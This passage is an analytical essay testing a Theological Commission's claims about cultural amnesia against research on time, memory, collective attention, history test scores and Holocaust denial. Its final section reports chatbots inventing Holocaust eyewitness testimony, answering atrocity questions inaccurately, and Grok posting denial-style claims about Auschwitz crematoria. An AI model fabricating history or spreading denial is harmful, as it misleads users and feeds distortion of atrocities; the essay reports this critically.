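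The Commission itself cites the Polish-British sociologist Zygmunt Bauman on the feeling that people consume time without living it, referring in footnote 70 to the Italian editions of *Consuming Life* (2007) and *Does Ethics Have a Chance in a World of Consumers?* (2008). In *Consuming Life*, Bauman describes "pointillist" time, broken into separate points like a painting made of dots. Each point seems to offer a fresh start, and none leads to the next. He connects this with the shift from a society of producers, who valued things that lasted, to a society of consumers, who must keep discarding things to make room for new ones. He also discusses early social networks, but as places where people learn to market themselves.

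The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa gives the most detailed account of causes in *Social Acceleration* (2005). He distinguishes faster technology from faster social change and a faster pace of life, and points out that faster technology should have slowed the pace of life by saving time. But if an email takes half as long as a letter, someone who sends four times as many messages spends twice as long on them. Rosa explains this partly by economic competition and partly by the cultural promise of a full life, since many people who no longer expect eternal life try to fit as much as possible into this one. This secular explanation is close to the Commission's view that the loss of eternity changes how people experience time.

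Rosa also writes of a "contraction of the present", an idea he takes from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe. The present here means the period in which people can rely on what they already know. A web designer who may have to relearn the job every few years has a shorter present than a carpenter whose methods will last a lifetime. Rosa traces the acceleration to the eighteenth century, with further surges around 1900 and since the 1980s.

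These writers support the Commission's description much better than its explanation. Several identified the condition before most people had used the web, and even the later ones treat digital technology as one part of a longer change. Digital culture may have made the condition worse, but on this evidence did not start it. The writers mostly interpret films, institutions and everyday life, so we can't tell from their agreement how far the change has gone.

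### From a lost past to a lost future

Koselleck gives the best philosophical support for the step from past to future, arguing in the same 1976 essay that people can't have expectations without experience. After a tsunami in 1933, the villagers of Aneyoshi in Japan put up a stone with a warning not to build houses below it. Their descendants obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of the village. The villagers could prepare for a future wave because they knew about earlier ones.

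But Koselleck also argued that people can't derive all their expectations from experience. In a farming society where little changed, children could expect roughly the life their grandparents had led. From the eighteenth century, Europeans increasingly expected the future to be unlike anything before it, and called this progress. In 1793 the French revolutionaries introduced a new calendar that counted years from the founding of their republic. Later, the idea of communism inspired enormous hopes before anyone had lived in a communist state. For perhaps two centuries, hope for the future grew as the past lost its authority.

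This is a serious difficulty for the Commission, though it can be answered. The revolutionaries knew the past they were rejecting. They could describe the privileges of the nobility in detail, and their plans consisted largely of abolishing them. The Commission writes of a present that no longer *knows* the past, which is different from disliking it. The inference therefore holds better for a culture that is ignorant of its past than for one that rebels against it, and the rebellious culture may still have a future in the Commission's sense.

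Research on amnesia seems to support the inference more directly. The review *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* describes H.M., a patient who lost most of his ability to form memories after brain surgery. When a researcher asked him in 1992 what he would do the next day, he replied, "whatever is beneficial".

In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences* (2007), Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues tested the connection systematically. They studied five people with amnesia whose hippocampus, a part of the brain needed for remembering events, was damaged on both sides. They asked these patients and ten healthy people to imagine scenes such as a beach, a pub or a future meeting with a friend. On a scale of richness from 0 to 60, the patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1. The patients often reported separate images that did not form a whole scene.

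The researchers then gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells that suited the scene, so that he would not have to retrieve them from memory, but his scenes were no better. This was only one man, but the result resembles the Commission's distinction between stored data and living memory, since having the materials did not enable him to put them together.

However, one of the five patients imagined scenes as well as the healthy participants, despite severe amnesia. Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, found the same in Jon, a man who had had amnesia since childhood. Both men had lost about half the volume of the hippocampus, but the remaining tissue was still active. *Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios* describes another exception. Losing memories of the past therefore usually makes it harder, but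 not impossible, to imagine the future.

Scientists also disagree about why memory and the ability to imagine the future can fail together. Some think the brain builds imagined futures by recombining details of past experiences. If so, a person who has lost those details has little from which to imagine a future, as the Commission would expect. Hassabis's team suggested instead that remembering and imagining both depend on the ability to build a coherent scene. Damage to that ability would weaken both, without one loss causing the other. Something similar could be true of societies. A long war or mass unemployment might leave people with little interest in either their history or their prospects, and teaching them more history would not necessarily restore their hope.

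### Whether a people is like a patient

The argument from amnesia depends on the assumption that a culture works somewhat like a brain. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* describes a model by Thomas Anastasio and colleagues that gives this comparison some support. In the model, individuals and groups form lasting memories in similar ways, by holding new information for a while, connecting it with what they already know and reducing it to a simpler general version. A country might first record a war in news reports and much later reduce it to a page in a schoolbook.

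But a single injury can't erase a people's memory as it can a patient's. The review *Collective Memory in the Digital Age* (2022) points out that collective memory depends on people sharing, discussing and often disputing the past. If one family forgets a strike, another may remember it, and if the whole town forgets, a historian may find the union's minutes.

Yamashiro, Liu and Zhang (2022), in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, note that K.C., one of the best-known amnesic patients, could not imagine events in his own future but could imagine what might happen to his community. K.C. had kept much of his general knowledge of the world, but he knew the past only as a set of facts and could not relive any event in it. If such knowledge was enough for him to picture a shared future, the Commission is wrong to suggest that only living memory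 is enough. The Commission could still reply that picturing a future is easier than hoping for one.

This distinction matters when researchers ask healthy people about the future. In March and April 2020, as the first pandemic lockdowns began, Yamashiro's team asked 912 American and British adults to list good or bad events in their own and their country's past and future, with a minute for each list. They could all do this, so they had not lost the ability to think of a future. But bad national events came to mind more easily than good ones, and the imbalance was greater for the future than for the past. When the team repeated the test with new participants after most restrictions had ended, people were still gloomy about the nation.

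These results fit the Commission's concern about hope better than its claim about forgetting. The participants could remember national events but still expected things to get worse. The Commission may be right that belief in continuity helps people act. *Our ways will not change* presents evidence that people become more considerate of others when they see their group's present and future as connected. This evidence does not show whether digital culture has weakened such beliefs.

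China is an awkward case. In *Chinese anticipate their country's future to be as bright*, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) asked 226 students and 220 other adults to imagine future events in their own lives or their country's, and to rate how positive each event was from 1 to 7. For events ten to fifteen years away, the students' ratings averaged 5.7 for the country and 5.4 for themselves, and the other adults' averaged 5.8 and 5.7. China has more internet users than any other country, so a thoroughly digital society can evidently be confident about its future. Earlier researchers attributed this optimism to strong national identity, satisfaction with the state of the country and positive news coverage. None of these proves that people know their history well.

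The Chinese study also bears on the feeling of powerlessness in §69. Students who thought their country had more control over events imagined a better national future, but the study found no such connection among the other adults. Feelings of control may affect hope in some groups, but these results don't establish a general rule.

### How fast public attention moves on

If people are living more and more in the moment, public attention should be moving on faster. Jean-Baptiste Michel and colleagues tried to measure this in *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (2011). They counted how often each year, such as "1951", appeared in books scanned by Google. Mentions of a year typically shot up when it arrived, stayed high for a short time and then fell. When the findings came out, the website Boing Boing (2010) reported that mentions of "1880" took 32 years to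 fall by half, while mentions of "1973" took ten. The Harvard Gazette (2010) concluded that humanity "is forgetting its past faster with each passing year".

This supports the Commission's belief that the past is losing its hold, but it is also evidence against digital culture being the original cause, because mentions of "1973" had already halved by 1983, before the web existed.

The result may also partly reflect a change in what Google scanned. *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* shows that scientific writing takes up a growing share of the English collection. Scientists cite many recent publications and print the year each time, so a mention of "1973" may only be the date of an article. Adding more of their work therefore raises the count for recent years, even if historians and novelists write about the past as much as ever.

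*Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) gives the Commission stronger support. The study tracked the fifty most popular hashtags in about 43 billion Twitter posts. A hashtag stayed in the top fifty for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016, about a third less. Hashtags still reached about the same peak popularity, but they rose and fell more steeply.

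The researchers explain this with a model in which topics compete for limited attention. People imitate one another, so a new topic grows quickly. The more they read about it, the sooner they get bored, and another topic takes over. When people produce and consume more posts, the cycle speeds up. On this explanation, attention gets shorter because there is more new material, and the storage of old material has little to do with it.

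Lorenz-Spreen's team found similar acceleration in a century of books and four decades of cinema ticket sales, which again suggests a change older than the internet. They found hardly any acceleration in visits to Wikipedia articles or citations of physics papers. People apparently behave differently when they want to know something than when they want to see what is new, even on the same phone. They may also remember an event for the rest of their lives after its hashtag drops out of the top fifty.

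Discussion of public figures who have died fades about as fast on Twitter as in the news, which also gives little reason to single out the internet. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) divides mentions of the dead into a burst of immediate discussion and a steady long-term level. The burst fell below the steady level after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter. The steady level was close to the rate of mentions before the person's death.

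Wikipedia is a better test of whether equal availability makes all times contemporary, because an article about a crash in 1960 is as easy to open as one about a crash in 2010. *Memory Remains* (García-Gavilanes, Mollgaard and colleagues, 2016), the first version of the study of plane crashes, counted 6.3 million visits to articles about new crashes in their first week and estimated that older articles gained about 9.8 million. For example, when a pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings plane in March 2015, many readers turned to the article about an American Airlines crash in New York in 2001, although no link connected the two articles.

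This counts against the idea of a present closed in on itself, since news led people to the past. It also counts against spatialisation, because readers did not treat all past crashes alike. The extra visits fell sharply for crashes more than about 45 years old. The researchers suggest that by then many people who remembered the event as adults had died, forgotten it or did not use Wikipedia. If this is the reason, the Commission is right about something important, because people looked for equally available records more often while living memory of the event survived.

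The calendar still matters online. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) uses daily visits to Wikipedia articles about five kinds of events and reports a rise in interest after about 365 days, probably because of anniversaries. People who return to an event a year later still have some sense of when it happened.

### A model of how attention fades

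Some forgetting is normal, so falling attention is not necessarily a sign of cultural decline. *The Universal Decay of Human Collective Memory* (Candia-Castro-Vallejos, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) proposes a formula for how forgetting usually proceeds. It uses the German scholar Jan Assmann's distinction between communicative memory, which people sustain by talking, and cultural memory, which they sustain by consulting records. This distinction resembles the Commission's contrast between living memory and stored data, but cultural memory in this model requires someone to look at the records.

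The model starts with an amount of attention N, all of it from conversation. Each year, some of this attention disappears at a rate p, and some passes into records at a rate r. Attention to the records then fades at a slower rate, q. Adding the two kinds of attention at time t gives:

S(t) = N/(p+r−q) · [(p−q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r·e^(−qt)]

Suppose N is 100 and we use the researchers' illustrative rates, where p is 0.75, r is 0.10 and q is 0.05. Then p+r−q is 0.80, and the formula becomes S(t) = 87.5e^(−0.85t) + 12.5e^(−0.05t). The first term halves about every ten months and the second about every fourteen years.

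| Years after the event | Attention from conversation | Attention from records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 9.0 | 27.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 9.6 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Records overtake conversation after about 2.7 years. The researchers' approximate formula for the changeover gives six years because it marks the later point when the fast decline is nearly over.

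The team compared this curve with citations of physics papers and patents, and with the online popularity of songs, films and athletes. It fitted better than the simpler curves earlier researchers had used. The switch from fast to slow decline came after roughly five to ten years for songs, films and papers, and after 15 to 30 for athletes. For songs, films and athletes, the team compared old and new examples at about the same date rather than following each one over time, so some of the apparent fading could be a difference between generations. The team did track citations of papers and patents over time. Many of these papers and patents date from the 1970s and 1980s, so a fast decline followed by a slow one is not peculiar to digital culture.

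Changing the rates shows how digital technology could help or harm. If people talked about the event for longer, so that p was 0.25, total attention after ten years would be 22 instead of 7.6. More of the conversation would have time to pass into records. This agrees with the Commission's view that stored data can't simply replace living memory, since in the model attention to records grows out of conversation.

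But digital technology also makes recording easier. If this tripled r to 0.30, attention after ten years would be 18. The same technology also produces much more new material, which competes with the old. If q also doubled to 0.10, attention would be 12 after ten years, still higher than in the original example, but only 1.6 after thirty years, compared with 2.8 in the original. The model can't determine which effect is larger, and the figures for these changes are only illustrations, but they show that a society could record far more of its life and still pay less attention to it a generation later.

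In *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity*, Candia and Uzzi (2020) used the model to test whether forgetting has sped up. They studied physics papers from 1950 to 1999 and American patents from 1976 to 1995, and found that newer work faded faster as the amount of information grew. Lorenz-Spreen's team had found almost no acceleration in citations from the same collection of physics journals, but they measured short-term rises and falls rather than the full course of forgetting, so the answer evidently depends on the measure. Almost all the papers and patents Candia and Uzzi studied predate smartphones and social media.

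All these measurements track public attention and do not directly capture collective memory, a limitation that *Persistence of collective memory of corporate bankruptcy events* acknowledges for visits, posts and citations. A family may keep a dead son's birthday every year without ever searching for his name, and someone who opens ten articles about plane crashes may remember none of them. Attention data can show that people have stopped discussing a subject publicly, but not whether it still shapes how they live.

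Candia and Uzzi found that as physicists and inventors forgot faster, they also seemed to become more selective about what they carried forward, which slowed the overall loss. In a physics department, lecturers and textbook writers do much of this selecting and revise their choices as the subject changes.

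## Other causes of forgetting, and whether people know less history

If attention to the past was already fading before the web, digital culture can't be the only cause. The International Theological Commission agrees and describes other causes in §§69–71, some much older than computers.

### Dependence on systems nobody controls

The Commission partly blames "gigantic bureaucracies overloaded with information" for the powerlessness and withdrawal it describes in §69. For example, a man whose benefits stop because two databases spell his name differently may call four offices without finding anyone who can correct the error.

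The Commission relies here on Christopher Lasch's *The Minimal Self*, a slightly surprising authority for a Vatican body. Maier (2025) notes in *Redeeming the tiny self* that Lasch had many Christian admirers but was never religious and always belonged to the old democratic left.

An extract in Radically Empirical's *Survival Mentality* (2013) lists habits of survivors that Lasch saw in ordinary people, including "selective apathy" and "renunciation of the past and the future". He thought people live this way in a bureaucratic society that they see as "a far-flung system of total control".

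Unlike the Commission, Lasch also explains why such people give up the past. People who have lost a great deal can't risk dwelling on it, so they concentrate on the present as "a defense against loss". Life then becomes a series of separate events with "no story, no pattern". He adds that people stop seeing themselves as the subject of a story partly because they feel like victims of circumstance.

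For Lasch, people feel powerless first and then let go of the past to protect themselves. The Commission says that forgetting leads to powerlessness. Its §69 begins "All this weakens people's confidence", and "all this" refers to the loss of historical sense in §68. Both processes may happen at once, but the remedies differ. If Lasch is right, a town that has lost its only factory needs some say in its future before a local history project will help much.

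Lasch's evidence came largely from success manuals, films, fiction and psychiatric writing. Fickle Ears' *Lasch—Survivalism* (2021), a musician's blog post, reasonably objects that many people must still have been telling stories, and that writers may have had good reasons for abandoning traditional narrative. Clark, in *The Culture of Survival*, defends Lasch with a report from January 2021, during the pandemic, that 38% of Americans saw themselves in "survival mode". Because of that timing, the figure is better evidence that danger makes people focus on the present than that modern life does.

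Some psychological research connects memory with a sense of control. Marshall Duke, Amber Lazarus and Robyn Fivush (2008) asked children twenty questions about their families, such as how their parents met. Those who knew more tended to have higher self-esteem and a stronger belief that they could influence what happened to them. Knowing the family's history may foster these traits, or children with these traits may learn more of it. It's also possible that neither causes the other and that happy families simply talk more.

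### Prosperity, science and resignation

The Commission takes its point about prosperity from the Bible, where people who are doing well forget God and "the history they have lived with Him". One of the verses it cites, Judges 2:10, describes a generation that grew up after Joshua's death without knowing the Lord or what he had done for Israel. Deuteronomy 8, which the Commission does not cite, makes the point about prosperity more clearly. In that chapter, Moses warns the Israelites that once they have eaten their fill and built fine houses, they may forget who brought them out of Egypt.

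The Commission also refers to Luke "12:31-21", presumably a misprint for 12:13–21, the parable of the rich fool. The fool plans to build bigger barns for his harvest and enjoy years of ease, but he dies that night. He has forgotten the future more than the past, which fits the Commission's view that memory and hope belong together.

Prosperity was already blamed for forgetting in Deuteronomy, so it can't by itself explain a new loss. Greater prosperity could, and average income worldwide is now several times what it was in 1950. But if that were the explanation, the rich should care least about the past, and surveys regularly find that people with higher incomes visit museums more often. Prosperity may well make people forget God without making them forget history. The Commission treats these as one kind of forgetting, as it must if it means the history of salvation, but a survey could find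 one without the other.

Faith in science, which promises relief "from the pain of memory", is a more recent cause of forgetting. Alain Brunet and colleagues (2018) tested a treatment that might seem to offer such relief. People with post-traumatic stress took propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, before reading aloud an account of their trauma. After six weekly sessions, their symptoms had improved more than those of people who took a placebo, but they had not forgotten the event. Relieving the pain of a memory can even help to pass it on, since a soldier who can bear to think about a battle may be more able to tell his children about it.

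The Commission describes resignation as accepting one's frailty without any great hope and simply "moving forward", as if advancing were all that mattered. In the same sentence it criticises an "emancipatory consciousness" that takes only a minimal memory from the past, as a stimulus to go further. These attitudes seem to belong to different people. A widower trying to get through the week may be resigned, but a campaigner for equal rights usually isn't. Such campaigners have also often had long memories and definite goals. Martin Luther King began his best-known speech, at the Lincoln Memorial in 1963, by recalling the Emancipation Proclamation, issued a hundred years earlier.

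### The global economy

In §71 the Commission blames a globalised economy for favouring "a single, mass-produced cultural model" at the expense of weaker cultures. It cites §13 of Francis's 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti*, under the heading "The end of historical consciousness". Just before that section, Francis accuses the global economy of exploiting local conflicts to impose one culture, and he presents the "growing loss of the sense of history" as a result.

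Francis then describes a belief that human freedom can create everything "starting from zero", which leaves people with little except consumption and individualism. He imagines someone who tells the young to ignore their history and look only to the future he offers them. This person needs them to be "shallow, uprooted and distrustful", so that they trust only his promises. In §14 Francis adds that people can weaken historical consciousness by emptying words such as "democracy" and "freedom" of meaning.

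Francis's explanation therefore includes people with a motive for making others forget, while the Commission's account of digital culture in §68 does not. He does not mention computers in these two paragraphs. A reader could accept his whole explanation and see the internet as one more channel through which powerful people spread their culture.

There is some evidence that economic development can break the transmission of a culture. Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2022) compared more than 6,500 languages and found that they tended to be more endangered where there were more roads and where people spent longer at school. When children stop learning their grandparents' language, they may also lose songs and stories that nobody has translated. The finding about roads supports the Commission's example of the motorway in §32, but it also shows that non-digital environments can wear away memory.

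### What digital culture could add

Digital culture might cause forgetting, speed up a loss that began for other reasons, or be a symptom of that loss. The decline of a village's annual procession, for example, could fit any of these. If attendance was steady until about 2012 and then fell as villagers bought smartphones, the phones are a plausible cause. If attendance had been falling since the cannery closed in 1985 and fell faster once smartphones arrived, the phones more likely sped up the decline. If the remaining teenagers are on their phones because their friends have moved to the city and there is nobody to walk with, the phones are a symptom.

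Dates alone can't show whether a technology caused forgetting, because a school may have closed in the same year that phones arrived. The effect is easier to isolate when a technology reaches similar places at different times. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another, and Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used the different dates to estimate its effect on students' mental health. The same method could show whether Facebook affected students' interest in history, but only if someone asked them about it at the time.

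Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. Those who left spent more time with family and friends, and knew less about current news. The extra time with family gives the Commission modest support, since relatives tell family stories when they are together, but the study did not measure whether anyone told more of them.

To test whether digital culture is a symptom of fading historical memory rather than a cause, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, starting before they had phones. If the children who cared least about their family's past later spent the most time online, phones could not have caused their indifference. Present evidence suggests that digital culture most plausibly speeds up a process already under way, because public attention was moving on from books and films more and more quickly before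 the web.

### A century of history tests

People complained of a loss of historical sense before computers were common. Two years before IBM sold its first personal computer, Lasch (1979) wrote in *The Culture of Narcissism* that Americans were "fast losing the sense of historical continuity". Complaints about young people's ignorance of history are even older, and American schools have tested students' knowledge of the subject for more than a century.

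In 1917 J. Carleton Bell and David McCollum published the results of testing Texas students on names, dates and events that history teachers thought every student should know. The average scores were 16% in the upper elementary grades, 33% in high school and 49% in college, according to Wineburg's *Think Today’s Students Don’t Know History?* (2018). Students knew 1492 but not 1776, and confused Thomas Jefferson with Jefferson Davis, the president of the Confederacy. Wineburg puts the number of students at 1,500, while Origins' *History Teaching* gives 668.

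Later tests caused similar alarm. In 1943 only 6% of 7,000 college freshmen could identify the thirteen original colonies. In 1976 nearly 2,000 freshmen averaged 21 correct answers out of 42. The book about the first national assessment of 17-year-olds, in the 1980s, called their ignorance "shameful" (Rothman, 1987, *Students’ Knowledge of History, Literature ‘Shameful,’ National Assessment Indicates*). Two-thirds of them could not place the Civil War in the correct half-century (American Historical Association, 1992).

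Wineburg concludes that a century of testing provides no evidence for a "gradual disintegration of cultural memory". He is certainly right that there was never a time when most students knew the facts. The comparison may even favor the earlier students because, according to Origins, fewer than one in ten school-age children attended high school in 1917, whereas almost all do now.

But similar scores don't prove that knowledge has stayed the same. In Barnes & Noble's longer extract from the same chapter, *Crazy for History*, Wineburg explains that since the 1930s testing companies have preferred questions that about half of students get right, and have dropped those that nearly everyone gets right or wrong. In 1936 one testing service said that ideally the average student "will make about half the possible score". Wineburg uses this to explain why students always look ignorant. It also weakens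 his case against decline, because testers who choose questions this way will get an average near half whether students know more or less than their grandparents did.

### American scores since 1994

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal testing programme, is better for detecting change because it repeats some questions and keeps the same scale. It has tested eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14, in American history since 1994. Their average score, on a scale from 0 to 500, rose from 259 that year to 267 in 2014, then fell to 263 in 2018 and 258 in 2022. About 8,000 pupils took the 2022 test, the most recent listed by NCES, the agency in charge of NAEP. NAEP last tested fourth- and twelfth-graders in history in 2010, so it has no recent results for pupils about to leave school.

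Eighth-graders in 2022 did about as well in U.S. history as those in 1994, when few families had the internet at home. *U.S. history scores hit all-time low among 8th graders* (Axios, 2023) correctly reports a record low, but the score was only one point below the 1994 score that Mahnken (2023) gives. According to NAEP, the difference is not statistically significant.

The rise and fall in between are harder to interpret. Scores rose while the web was spreading, which doesn't fit well with a claim about digital culture in general. They fell as smartphones reached most teenagers. Pew found that 37% of American teenagers had a smartphone in 2012, and that 95% had one or had access to one in 2018. The timing therefore fits the view that phones are to blame, rather than the internet as a whole.

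Miguel Cardona, the education secretary at the time, said the pandemic had a "profound impact" on learning. The pandemic may explain much of the fall after 2018, but four of the nine points were lost before it began. Cardona also criticised states for "banning history books and censoring educators".

Scores in mathematics and reading also fell over roughly the same period, so the cause was probably not specific to history. *Long-Term NAEP Shows Growth for 9-Year-Olds, More Disappointment for Teens* (Mahnken, 2026) reports that in the long-term national tests in those subjects, released in June 2026, nine-year-olds had recovered an average of four points since 2022, while teenagers' results remained disappointing. Phones could be partly responsible for the declines in mathematics and reading too. If so, they made learning harder in general, and the Commission would need other evidence that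 they weaken the sense of history in particular.

Few other countries have repeated a national history test for so long, but Australia has tested civics and citizenship, which overlaps with history, since 2004. The share of Year 10 pupils reaching the proficient standard rose to 49% in 2010, then fell to 38% in 2019 and 28% in 2024. This resembles the American pattern, though a pupil may know how parliament works without knowing its history.

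### Interest in the past

Many Americans were interested in the past in 1994, which one would not expect if people were losing their sense of history. That year, Roy Rosenzweig and David Thelen's team interviewed some 1,500 Americans for *The Presence of the Past* (1998). In their national sample, 91% had looked at photographs with family or friends in the previous year, 57% had visited a history museum or historic site, and 36% had looked into their family's history. Many people who remembered school history as boring were deeply interested in their own families' past.

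In surveys by the National Endowment for the Arts, the share of American adults who had visited a historic park, monument, building or neighbourhood in the previous year fell from 37% in 1982 to 24% in 2012. The steepest fall came between 2002 and 2008, before most Americans had smartphones, and by 2017 the share had risen to 28%. In England, the proportion of adults who visited a museum or gallery in a year grew from about 42% in 2005–06 to about 50% in 2018–19, while smartphones were spreading.

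American colleges awarded about 34,600 history degrees in 2008 and 24,300 in 2017, according to the historian Benjamin Schmidt, who connects the fall with students' worries about jobs after the financial crisis. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that students are less interested in history, since someone who chooses a nursing degree may still read about history in their free time.

Digital technology has also given people new ways to pursue an interest in the past. *The Rest Is History*, a British podcast that began in 2020, had more than ten million downloads a month by 2024, and its hosts often spend several hours on one subject. These listeners are not limiting themselves to the "fleeting moment" of §68, though they may be people who would once have read history books.

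Family history has also become easier to research and more commercial. *MIT Technology Review* estimated that more than 26 million people had taken a home ancestry test by early 2019. A customer who finds out that she is 12% Scandinavian has received only stored data, since she can't learn from the percentage which ancestors migrated or why. Some customers soon forget the result, while others contact cousins they didn't know and ask them for the story.

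### Facts and historical consciousness

A pupil who knows the date and death toll of the Marcinelle mine disaster would do better in a test than a victim's granddaughter who gets both wrong but attends the memorial service every year, though the granddaughter may have the stronger historical consciousness.

Bell and McCollum, who made the Texas test, knew that facts were only part of the subject. According to an essay also titled *Crazy for History*, they began by listing five possible meanings of "the historic sense", including the ability to understand present events in light of the past and the ability to construct a probable account from conflicting documents. They then tested names and dates, which are much easier to mark.

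According to the Origins article, many in a group of professional historians also did badly on short factual questions its writer gave them. The American Historical Association's *American History in Schools and Colleges* (1944), published a year after the alarm over college freshmen, concluded that Americans knew "a reasonable amount" of their history. It also warned that facts learned by drill are useful mainly for quizzes and arguments.

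The public may have adopted the testers' view of history. In Peter Burkholder and Dana Schaffer's 2020 survey of about 1,800 Americans, two-thirds regarded history as little more than names, dates and events. But 84% thought it was as valuable as professional subjects such as engineering or business.

Different questions can reveal memories that the usual tests miss. Wineburg and Chauncey Monte-Sano (2008) asked 2,000 American high-school students and 2,000 adults aged 45 or over to name the most famous Americans in history, leaving out presidents. Eight of the ten most popular names were the same in both groups, and the students' top three were Martin Luther King, Rosa Parks and Harriet Tubman. So the generations had more historical memory in common than the test results suggest. But the researchers collected these answers before teenagers had smartphones, and students could know that Tubman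 was famous without knowing much about slavery.

*Youth and History* (1997), edited by Magne Angvik and Bodo von Borries, comes closest to measuring historical consciousness. In the mid-1990s their team surveyed some 30,000 adolescents, most of them about 15, in more than two dozen countries and regions, mainly in Europe. Besides testing some knowledge, they asked the students what history meant to them, how they imagined life forty years earlier and what they expected of the next forty years. No one has repeated the survey on that scale. Putting the same questions to today's 15-year-olds, who grew up with smartphones, would test the Commission's claim better than another quiz on names and dates.

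## Denial and invented versions of the past

In §70 the International Theological Commission writes that cultural amnesia "leaves room for" ideological reconstructions of the past, revisionism and denialism, which people use to legitimise "power games" or justify "painful conflicts".

The Commission gives no example and cites nobody, but its claim is cautious. On this view, false versions of history should win more believers where people know less about the past, but somebody still has to want to spread them.

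### Revision, revisionism and denial

The Commission doesn't define its three terms, which overlap. An ideological reconstruction arranges facts, many of them true, to suit a present cause. For example, a schoolbook might describe the invasions a country suffered but leave out those it launched. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) defines revisionism as reinterpreting or altering historical facts "to serve political, ideological, or cultural agendas". A revisionist in this sense often admits that an event happened but changes who was to blame or how many people died, while a denialist claims that it never happened.

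*AI and the Holocaust* (Makhortykh, 2024), a report for the UN agency UNESCO, uses "denial" only for the claim that the Holocaust, the Nazi murder of six million Jews, did not take place. It calls deliberate attempts to excuse or minimise the Holocaust "distortion".

Historians revise their accounts when the evidence changes, and deniers exploit this by calling themselves revisionists. The French historian Henry Rousso introduced the word *négationnisme* in 1987 so that people would stop using that respectable name for them.

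The correction of the Auschwitz death toll is an example of ordinary revision. For decades the memorial put the number of dead at four million, a figure from a Soviet commission. Franciszek Piper, a historian at the museum, used deportation records to show that about 1.1 million people had died at the camp, around a million of them Jews, and the museum changed its plaques. Deniers presented the correction as proof that the total of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust was wrong too, although historians had not based that total on the Soviet figure.

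One way to tell honest from dishonest revision of history is to check whether the mistakes favour one side. When the British writer David Irving sued the American historian Deborah Lipstadt for calling him a Holocaust denier, the historian Richard Evans checked Irving's footnotes for the defence. He found that the errors consistently favoured Hitler, whereas a careless writer would have erred in both directions. In 2000 the judge ruled that Irving had deliberately misrepresented the evidence.

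Irving had spent decades in archives and knew far more about Nazi Germany than most people who accept the facts, so ignorance does not explain why he wrote what he did, though it may help to explain why some readers believed him.

### How many people deny the Holocaust

Many people know little about the Holocaust. In January 2025, the Claims Conference, which negotiates compensation for survivors, published a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of eight countries. Forty-eight percent of the Americans surveyed could not name a single camp or ghetto. In France, 46% of those aged 18 to 29 had not heard of the Holocaust or weren't sure whether they had, though this figure comes from a small part of the French sample.

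In *The Mnemonic Paradox*, Makhortykh (2026) finds it paradoxical that awareness of genocide is so low when people have never had so much good information about it. He mainly blames search engines and social media for not prioritizing material from memorials. This may be part of the reason, but a single survey can't show that people used to know more.

Not knowing a fact is also different from denying it. In 2019 the Pew Research Center asked nearly 11,000 American adults how many Jews died in the Holocaust, and 45% chose about six million. Most of the others said they were unsure or guessed too high or too low. Among non-Jews who guessed too low, about nine in ten felt neutral or warm towards Jews, much the same as among those who guessed too high. Most of the people who guessed too low were therefore probably mistaken about the number rather than trying to deny or minimize the Holocaust.

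Surveys of Holocaust denial can be badly misleading. In December 2023 YouGov asked 1,500 American adults for *The Economist* whether the Holocaust was a myth, and 20% of those under 30 agreed. YouGov's respondents had volunteered to take online surveys. When Pew then put the question to a panel it had recruited at random by post, only 3% of those under 30 agreed.

People who volunteer for paid surveys sometimes click through without reading, or lie about their age to qualify. In an earlier Pew test of such a survey, 12% of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers inflate estimates of rare beliefs the most. Suppose 3% of a group really think the Holocaust is a myth, and one respondent in five picks yes or no at random. The survey would show about 12%, ten points of which would come from the random answers.

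So ignorance of the Holocaust is common, but outright denial is rare, at least in the United States. This is compatible with the Commission's claim that amnesia "leaves room" for denial, but most people who know little about the Holocaust evidently don't deny it.

### What chatbots get wrong

Makhortykh's 2024 UNESCO report, which the World Jewish Congress helped to commission, lists five dangers. AI systems may invent facts, repeat denial because of biased data, or reduce a complicated history to its best-known episodes. People may also use them to fake recordings, and extremists may manipulate them into spreading hatred.

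In one of the report's examples, Google's chatbot Bard sometimes invented eyewitness testimony when people asked about lesser-known events of the Holocaust. This closely fits the Commission's argument that false history fills gaps in memory, since the invented testimony filled a gap in the record.

In *High-Risk Memories?*, Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026) found a similar pattern. In September 2023, they asked three chatbots 74 questions about wartime atrocities in Ukraine, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. At best, about half of a chatbot's answers in a given language fully agreed with the accounts of Western and Ukrainian experts. For general questions about the Holocaust, two of the chatbots reached about 70% in English, but they did worse on less famous events, such as the 1941 pogrom in Lviv. Companies have long since replaced these chatbots, so the percentages are now only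 of historical interest, but people do ask the newer ones about such events. Makhortykh describes a 2025 survey of 1,000 people per country in which 18.6% of Americans and 12.7% of Germans said they had asked a chatbot about the Holocaust.

The most notorious case concerned Auschwitz, one of the best-documented crimes in history, so a gap in the record can't explain it. On 17 November 2025 Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, wrote in French that plans of the Auschwitz crematoria showed facilities for disinfection. Two days later the post was still online and had a million views, according to the news report *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*.

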